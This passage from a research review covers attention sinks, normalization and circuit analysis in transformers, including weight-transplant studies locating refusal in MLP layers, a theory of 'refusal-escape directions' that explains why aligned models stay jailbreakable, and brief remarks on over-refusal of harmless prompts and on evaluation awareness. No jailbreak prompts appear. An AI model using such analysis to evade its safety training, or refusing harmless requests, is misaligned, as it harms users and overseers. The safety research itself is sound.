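A better test of the hypothesis would use the same harmful and refusal examples to penalize some other property of the heads. If that penalty worked equally well, the effect would not be specific to sinks. Another test would reverse the sign of the penalty and check whether the model became more harmful.

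### Moving refusal from one model to another

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) provide counter-evidence in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, a study of which weights safety training changes. They copied selected weights from a model trained to refuse harmful requests into a matching model without that training, then counted how often the hybrid refused. If refusal depends mainly on the attention weights, copying those should restore it.

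The researchers used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama 3.1 8B. For each test, they chose 30 harmful prompts that the trained model refused and the other model in the pair answered. The table shows how many of these prompts each hybrid refused.

| Source of the weights | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 |
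| RealSafe-R1-7B | All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft (8B) | All attention weights | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft (8B) | All MLP weights | 21 | 4 | 17 |

A larger test of the RealSafe pair gave a similar result. The MLP hybrid refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts, and the attention hybrid refused 8. The MLP hybrid also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid. The researchers had selected these harmless prompts as likely to cause mistaken refusals, so the rate would be lower in normal use. Still, copying the weights evidently transfers some over-caution along with the useful refusals.

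The gap between MLP and attention weights may come partly from the MLPs having more weights, about four times as many as the attention blocks in Llama 3.1 8B and about seven times as many in the Qwen model. Copying equal numbers of weights would make the comparison fairer. The second pair may differ in more than safety training, because its refusing model started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

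Zong and colleagues also copied the MLP weights four layers at a time. The ninth to twelfth layers were the most useful block to copy first in all six combinations of model pair and test. In the larger test, copying this block alone produced 13 refusals out of 100. Adding more blocks usually helped, but the effects were not additive. Copying the best six of the seven blocks produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced that to 61.

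Massive activations usually form before the ninth layer in related Qwen and Llama models, so the MLPs that matter most for refusal are probably not the ones that create attention sinks. This counts against the idea that safety training stores refusal mainly in the components that create the sinks.

### What the transplants left out

None of the transplants tested normalization weights or embeddings separately. The attention hybrids received the query, key, value and output matrices, and the MLP hybrids received the three MLP matrices. The experiments that copied whole ranges of layers also moved only attention and MLP weights.

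Zong and colleagues do not report results for a hybrid with all of the refusing model's attention and MLP weights. Such a hybrid would differ from the refusing model only in its normalization weights, embeddings and output layer. The researchers chose only test prompts that the refusing model had refused, so any prompts the hybrid failed to refuse would give a useful estimate of how much those remaining parts matter, apart from randomness in the generated text.

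Two studies suggest that reinforcement learning finetuning rarely changes normalization weights much. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this training changes only a small share of a model's weights and almost never those of the normalization layers. In one run in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025), about 72 percent of all weights had no significant updates, and the normalization weights were almost entirely unchanged.

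Both papers then trained only the weights that had changed. The resulting models performed about as well as fully trained ones, or slightly better, so changes to the normalization weights were hardly necessary for what these models learned. However, the papers used the same two training methods and studied reinforcement learning in general, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal.

Rounding may explain part of the pattern. In the 16-bit format that many language models use, the closest representable number to 1 is about 0.004 away. Rounding can therefore erase a tiny update to a normalization gain near 1, while the same update still changes a much smaller weight.

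New MLP outputs also change the normalization denominators, even when the normalization weights stay the same. They can also change a head's queries, and therefore how much attention the head gives the sink. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows where a model stores refusal, not how it computes it. A copied MLP could cause a refusal partly by changing later denominators or switching heads on and off, and in their experiment the refusal would still be attributed to the MLP.

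### A theory of refusal-escape directions

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) presents a theory of why jailbreaks exist, in which normalization plays a role. The theory treats the change from a refused prompt to a successful jailbreak as a continuous path through the space of input embeddings.

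At each point on the path, let $y$ be a direction in the model's final hidden state that points from refusing toward answering. If $J$ is the derivative of that state with respect to the input, then $J^\top y$ is the input direction that most increases the tendency to answer. Let $U$ contain the input directions that change how the model understands the harmful request. The refusal-escape direction is the part of $J^\top y$ outside $U$:

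$$r=P_{U^\perp}\,J^\top y.$$

For example, suppose that $J^\top y=(3,4)$ and only the first coordinate affects how the model interprets the request. Then $r=(0,4)$. A small step along the second coordinate makes the model more likely to answer without changing its interpretation of the request. If $r$ were zero, any small step that made the model more likely to answer would also change that interpretation.

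Chen and colleagues prove that $r$ splits exactly into five parts:

$$r=r_{\text{norm}}+r_{\text{attention}}+r_{\text{MLP}}+r_{\text{residual}}+r_{\text{terminal}}.$$

The proof follows the directions in $U$ forward through the model and the direction $y$ backward. At each step, it separates the part of the backward signal that matches the harmful meaning from the rest. Some of the matching part may stop matching when it passes back through a component, and that component's contribution to $r$ comes from what stops matching. The terminal part of $r$ comes from the portion of $y$ that already doesn't match the harmful meaning at the model's final hidden state.

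A two-coordinate example shows how normalization makes the gradient leak outside the direction that carries harmful meaning. Suppose a token's vector is $(2,0)$ and the harmful meaning depends on the direction $(1,1)$ after normalization. RMSNorm with a gain of 1 cancels small changes along the token's vector, so the gradient with respect to that vector keeps only the second coordinate of $(1,1)$. It points along $(0,1)$, up to a constant factor, and the part of $(0,1)$ perpendicular to $(1,1)$ is $(-0.5,\,0.5)$. The leak would disappear if the harmful meaning depended on a direction perpendicular to the token's vector.

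Residual connections leak for another reason. When a direction $u$ in the residual stream passes through a block, the residual connection adds the block's response to $u$ itself. A backward signal can match this sum without matching either term, so it leaks as it passes back along the two branches.

### What the theorems establish

Chen and colleagues prove that the normalization and residual sources are zero throughout a region of harmful inputs only if certain consistency conditions hold. Otherwise, any input where one of the sources is zero has inputs arbitrarily close to it where that source is nonzero.

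This doesn't establish that normalization makes models easy to jailbreak. A source can be nonzero but far too small to matter. The sources can also cancel, so $r$ can be zero even if all its parts are nonzero. The same proof would apply to attention and MLP sources, because it uses only the smoothness of the functions. The theory treats normalization and residual connections differently from attention and the MLPs because it assumes that attention and the MLPs must adjust to remove $r$.

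The results depend on two assumptions. The first is that, near each harmful input, a definite set of directions captures everything that affects the model's understanding of the request. The analysis considers only the immediate effect of small changes, so it ignores meaning that depends on larger or combined changes. The second is that all the functions involved are analytic, so their values in any small region determine their values throughout a connected domain. This is reasonable for RMSNorm, softmax and SiLU.

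Analyticity leads to a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Removing $r$ exactly on harmful inputs determines how attention and the MLPs must adjust throughout the surrounding region. If harmless inputs in that region require a different adjustment, no setting of the weights can meet both requirements exactly.

This result has limited practical importance because it rules out only meeting both demands exactly. No analytic function can be exactly 0 on one interval and exactly 1 on another, but $1/(1+e^{-100x})$ is within 0.00005 of 0 for every $x$ below −0.1 and of 1 for every $x$ above 0.1. A model could similarly come close enough to meeting both demands. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reducing $r$ below some threshold may be enough, and that they have not proved that real models meet the theorem's condition.

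### Which source the experiments favor

Chen and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and each of five kinds of jailbreak, they collected 100 pairs of prompts, each pairing a prompt the model refused with a version of it that the model answered. They then measured how much each source contributed along a straight path between the two prompts' embeddings.

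The terminal source aligned most consistently with the change from refusing to answering. The contributions of normalization, attention, MLPs and residual connections were more scattered. Normalization contributed in these measurements, but it did not stand out.

Even the result for the terminal source may depend on how the researchers set up the measurement. They had no independent way to find the directions that carry harmful meaning, so they used the single direction that most affected refusal at the original prompt. Because an input has thousands of dimensions, this choice treats nearly every other change as preserving the request's meaning. It also makes a large terminal source likely. If $y$ and the harmful direction were 80 degrees apart at the end of the model, 98 percent of $y$'s length would fall outside that direction and count as terminal.

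The experiments also don't test whether reducing any of the sources prevents jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues list this as future work, along with comparisons against failed jailbreaks and harmless changes to prompts. Without such tests, the decomposition describes how a model's sensitivity is distributed but doesn't identify what causes a jailbreak.

### Demonstrated, suggestive and possible links

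Interventions on open models of up to 8 billion parameters provide evidence for two effects relevant to safety. False attention sinks make models diverge on repeated words, and entropy neurons change a model's confidence through the final normalization. Neither result is about refusal. It is still unknown whether larger or more recent models fail on repeated words for the same reason.

The link between sink divergence and harmful fine-tuning is suggestive. The defense works, but the only evidence that it works because of sinks is a correlation and an experiment whose descriptions contradict each other. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also implicates attention sinks in failures of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model.

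In theory, normalization could play a role in jailbreaks, but the transplant experiments found that MLP weights alone can account for much of refusal. No one in these studies changed normalization to see whether refusals changed. The attribution graph in which error nodes hide the cause of a refusal doesn't show whether normalization is involved, since the unexplained part of a graph could contain almost anything.

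None of these studies tests deception or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). Normalization and attention sinks affect nearly everything a transformer computes, so they could well affect these behaviors too, but the same argument applies to any behavior. Researchers could test this directly by recording how much attention each head gives the sink on ordinary prompts, imposing those values during a safety evaluation, and checking whether the model behaves differently.

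## Ways to extend circuit analysis to these components

An attribution graph with frozen attention shows what a head moved between tokens but not why it attended to those tokens. Several newer methods trace what produced the attention pattern. Normalization is harder to trace, and even attribution rules designed for transformers mostly treat its denominator as a constant.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

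Before the softmax, a head's score for two tokens is a product of one vector from each. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this to extend Anthropic's attribution graphs. They train an SAE on the residual stream of each layer and write the score as

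$$s=\Big(\sum_i a_i f_i+b+e\Big)^{\!\top}W_{QK}\,\Big(\sum_j a'_j f_j+b+e'\Big).$$

The first bracket describes the query token and the second the key token. The $f$ are feature directions, the $a$ are their activations, $b$ is a bias, $e$ and $e'$ are the SAE's reconstruction errors, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "Sue" after a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary". Kamath and colleagues found that two separate matches contribute to the attention from the last "Mary" to "Sue". The numbers in this table are invented to show the same pattern.

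| Query side (last "Mary") | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle | Key: bias and error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary" | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Bias and error | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The nine terms add up to the score, 8.0, and the two matches supply 6.5 of it.

An analyst also needs to know which heads matter for a given edge. This is hard between distant layers, because information can take a huge number of paths through successive heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing features after every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer of heads and splits into one contribution per head. However, this makes edges through the MLPs nonlinear, so they may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

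The tests were steering experiments on single prompts. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers selected the 3 to 10 percent of heads that contributed most and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally". The model stopped copying and predicted generic aunts' names. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads, so other heads seem to compensate when some stop attending. Earlier tests with frozen attention could not detect this compensation.

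A graph without attention also fails to explain why Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The graphs for both prompts trace back to similar features on the word "banana", but different attention heads carry those features. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

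These case studies are convincing, but they don't measure how often the top feature pairs predict what happens to attention. The method is also limited to explaining attention scores. Attention weights depend on the scores of other tokens too, including the sink. An analyst can split the sink's score into feature pairs in the same way, but has to check by hand whether other tokens are affecting the weights. If the SAE was trained without the first token, most of the sink's score would end up in the error terms.

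The analysis still linearizes normalization, and the formula above leaves out RoPE. Models such as Qwen3 also normalize each query and key separately, so their attention scores split into pairs only if those normalization denominators are frozen too.

### Softmax competition, biases and rotation in ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a method that attributes the attention weight itself, using only one forward pass and no SAE. It uses singular value decomposition to split a head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, and treats whatever an earlier component writes along one of these directions as a candidate signal.

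Let $C_{ij}$ be the amount that signal $i$ adds to the score of token $j$. The credit of signal $i$ for the attention on token $s$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is}-\sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt,$$

where $p(t)$ contains the attention weights after multiplying all scores by $t$. A signal that adds 5 to every token's score gets no credit, because it doesn't change the weights. A signal that leaves token $s$ alone but lowers the sink's score by 5 gets positive credit. ACC++ then removes signals in order of credit until the attention on $s$ falls below a threshold of 1.5 to 2.5 times an even share. For the twentieth token in a text, an even share is 5 percent, so the higher threshold is 12.5 percent.

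RoPE would normally give each head a different query-key matrix for every distance. ACC++ instead moves the rotation $R^d$ at position $d$ to the token's side of the query matrix, using

$$M_d=W_Q R^d W_Q^{\dagger},$$

where $W_Q^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse. Applying $M_d$ and then $W_Q$ gives the same query as applying $W_Q$ and then rotating. A similar step turns query and key biases into constant vectors added to the tokens. Each head then has a single matrix for all positions. The scores correctly include the rotation, but position still gets no node of its own.

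On the indirect object task, ACC++ produced much smaller graphs than its predecessor, ACC. The last column shows the share of signals that passed an interpretability test.

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

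The interpretability test is lenient. A language model describes the contexts where a signal is strong, and the signal passes if a judge model accepts the description significantly more often for those contexts than for random ones. The pass rate was lowest in the largest model, which is a reason for caution about even larger models. Better evidence comes from ablation, where removing the selected signals affected task performance much more than removing random signals.

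ACC++ also showed that name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small receives different signals depending on the order of the names, which component-level circuits don't show. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly" followed by another "Jack", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

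The method stops at MLPs, so it shows that an MLP wrote a signal but not what caused the MLP to write it. It also recalculates attention by adding up the remaining contributions, which holds the normalization denominators fixed.

### Attention in automatic circuit discovery

Automatic circuit discovery usually relies on gradients, which can vanish at the softmax. Suppose two tokens each get half of a head's attention and have the same value vector. Lowering one token's score shifts attention to the other and leaves the output unchanged, so both scores have a gradient of zero, even though lowering both would change the output. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

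The GIM method recalculates the softmax with a temperature of 2 during the backward pass, which evens out the attention weights and preserves more of the gradient. It also freezes normalization and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities. On a benchmark of circuits in four models, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best gradient-based alternative and 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, GIM scored about the same as the best alternative.

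Attention sinks also make gradients a poor way to predict when a head will start attending to an ordinary token. If a sink has a score of 8 and two ordinary tokens have scores of 0, the gradient predicts that raising one ordinary score to 10 would add 0.3 percentage points to that token's attention. The actual increase is 88 points.

### Replacing attention layers with sparse units

A different approach replaces the attention layer with one that is easier to interpret, as transcoders do for MLPs. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an early attempt. Some heads in their wide replacement layers were interpretable, but the researchers could not resolve difficulties in training the layers. They also found evidence that models spread single attention behaviors over several heads. When they restricted each learned attention feature to one head, they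 usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) made such a replacement work with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). A Lorsa layer has thousands of small heads, called units, that each read one direction and write one direction. The units are trained to reproduce the original layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of a layer, and only the 128 with the largest outputs are active at any token. Groups of units share query and key weights, which limits the layer to eight times the original's parameters.

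He et al. compared Lorsa units with SAE features on Pythia-160M, using automated ratings of how well a description predicts a unit's activity. Of 24 comparisons between layers, Lorsa was significantly better in 6 and worse in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found units for arithmetic. On "36+62=", three units together identify the first number as 36. One indicates that the number is between 27 and 43, another that its last digit is between 4 and 6, and the third that its last digit is between 6 and 8.

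Some Lorsa units only attend to the start token, so a graph can include attention sinks as nodes. But the other units also use softmax attention, and a sink can still set the threshold for each of them. Finding that threshold requires splitting the units' attention scores as well.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced a public version for Qwen3-1.7B in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each Lorsa node lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. The announcement gives no figures for how closely the combined model matches Qwen3-1.7B, and the ratings for Pythia don't measure this.

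Small errors in single layers can add up. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs about as well as replacements made of the model's own neurons, but changed the model's predictions substantially more. Complete replacement models also have no units for normalization, so a linear graph still has to use the normalization denominators from the original run.

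Retraining the model can also simplify its attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to use fewer attention connections. In ten attribution graphs, explaining 90 percent of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in the original. The resulting circuits describe the retrained model and not necessarily the original, which is also a limitation of circuits from models without LayerNorm.

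### Passing credit through the normalization denominator

Layer-wise relevance propagation seems like a natural way to trace the denominator. It passes credit for the output backward through the model, using a separate rule for each kind of layer. But its usual rule for normalization also freezes the denominator. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) explains why. If credit is the gradient multiplied by the input, the credit $\mathcal R$ before and after LayerNorm is related by

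$$\sum_i \mathcal R(x_i)=\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\Big)\sum_i\mathcal R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, only about 0.001 percent of the total credit remains.

RMSNorm turns the vector $(3,4,0,0)$ into $(1.2,1.6,0,0)$. Under the ordinary gradient, the first two inputs get credits of 0.768 and −0.768 for the first output, which sum to zero. The negative credit reflects a real effect, because enlarging the second input shrinks the first output. Freezing the denominator changes the credits to 1.2 and 0, which sum to the first output's value but omit this effect.

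Recent work still uses such rules. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) freezes the RMSNorm denominator but lets gradients pass through attention. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) passes credit through normalization unchanged, which for RMSNorm assigns the same credit as freezing the denominator.

Relevance rules can still improve circuit discovery a lot. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradients in attribution patching with relevance scores and compared both methods with real activation patching on 100 indirect object prompts. The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching for four of the eight models.

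| Model | Residual stream, gradients | Residual stream, RelP | MLP outputs, gradients | MLP outputs, RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP changes how it handles activation functions as well as normalization, so these results don't show how much freezing normalization helped. The activation rule may account for much of the gain, since removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small did not make ordinary attribution patching more accurate.

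To isolate the effect of freezing, Edin and colleagues ran GIM with the denominator frozen and again with gradients passing through it, and used each version to rank input tokens by their contribution to a model's answer. Comprehensiveness measures how much the answer worsens when the top tokens are removed (higher is better), and sufficiency measures how much it worsens when only those tokens remain (lower is better). The scores are averages over their six datasets.

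| Model | Comprehensiveness, frozen | Comprehensiveness, free | Sufficiency, frozen | Sufficiency, free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Freezing was better on both measures in four of the five models and gave a mixed result in Qwen2.5 3B, so it is a good default for ranking inputs. Denominators may matter even so, because the comparison removed whole tokens, which is a large change, and a gradient describes only small ones. Freezing would still give an entropy neuron almost no credit.

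An analyst can recover the missing part by running the backward pass both ways and subtracting. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) derives this difference for normalized queries. If $\hat q=q/s$, where $s$ is the root mean square of the $d$ entries of $q$, then

$$\frac{\partial\hat q}{\partial q}=\frac1s\Big(I-\frac{\hat q\,\hat q^{\top}}{d}\Big).$$

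Freezing the denominator keeps only $I/s$, so the other term is the effect that passes through the denominator. A graph could give that term its own edge. That edge would still be a local slope, so recalculating the denominator is the only reliable method for large changes.

### Auditing an existing circuit

Researchers can test a published circuit for these omissions without rebuilding it. The compute estimates below assume 500 prompts of 20 tokens and a model with 8 billion parameters. One forward pass over all the prompts then takes roughly a second on a current data-center GPU.

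| Test | Result that would overturn the claim | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plot norms by layer and position | The effect disappears once clean and corrupted prompts have massive activations at the same tokens | One pass, plus a repeat of the patching if the prompts don't match |
| Analyze with and without the first token | A head said to copy content has its effect by changing its attention to the first token | A few passes per head |
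| Compare free and frozen denominators | A node's effect vanishes or reverses when the denominator is free | Two passes per component, or about 35 minutes for 1,024 heads |
| Check error outside PC1 | Most of the circuit's features overlap with PC1 and are missing from a second SAE | Minutes, or far more if someone has to train the second SAE |
| Change positions and lengths | The model still answers correctly, but the circuit no longer reproduces its answers | Two passes per condition, each about 50 times as expensive at 1,000 tokens |

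These tests have no established pass marks. A reasonable baseline is how much the circuit changes when researchers repeat the original analysis on a new sample of prompts.

A useful first check is whether the components' contributions add up to the quantity they are supposed to explain. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 normalize each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and an analysis that ignores this gets the sizes of the contributions wrong. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the heads' contributions in an OLMo model came to 3.05 times the correct total when the analysis omitted this normalization and 0.9999 times when it included it. A correct total doesn't validate freezing the normalization denominators, though, because contributions computed with frozen denominators always add up on the original prompt.

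The norm plot is mainly a check on the prompts. In Llama 2 7B, the first period or newline has massive activations, so a corrupted prompt with an extra period can move an attention sink, and patching then swaps the sink along with the content. The plot should flag every token whose vector norm is more than ten times the median. If a circuit node is at a flagged token, later blocks read a nearly constant vector there, so a claim that the node carries the word's meaning needs separate evidence.

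To test the first token's role, a researcher can put a start marker before every prompt, keep it in every run, and compare the analysis with and without contributions from that position. Deleting the first token is a poorer test because the next token would become the sink. The researcher can also separate copying from switching in each important head, testing copying by patching what the head takes from ordinary tokens while holding their total share of its attention fixed, and switching by patching that share while holding the content fixed.

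Comparing free and frozen denominators at the final normalization requires no extra runs, because researchers can calculate both effects from stored vectors. For earlier layers, the comparison requires two ablation runs, one with every denominator fixed at its original value. Some disagreement between the two effects is normal, but it matters when it changes which components belong in the circuit. The test should therefore include components outside the circuit, especially last-layer neurons with long output vectors. If one of these has a larger effect than the published nodes, the circuit is incomplete.

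The PC1 check applies only to circuits built from learned features. It requires activations from many ordinary texts, because a few hundred similar prompts would give a misleading PC1. A large error outside PC1 means the features may have missed much of what the model represents, but it doesn't refute the circuit. The researcher should then drop the features that overlap with PC1, rank the rest again and check whether they lead to the same explanation.

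For the last test, the researcher adds 100 or 1,000 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt, changes the distance between the relevant words and reverses their order. The researcher keeps the circuit the same and replaces all activations outside it with averages, which have to come from prompts of the same length because activations also carry information about position. If the full model starts to fail, the researcher can't conclude anything about the circuit. If only the circuit fails, it may still be correct for the original prompts, but it isn't a general account of how the model does the task.
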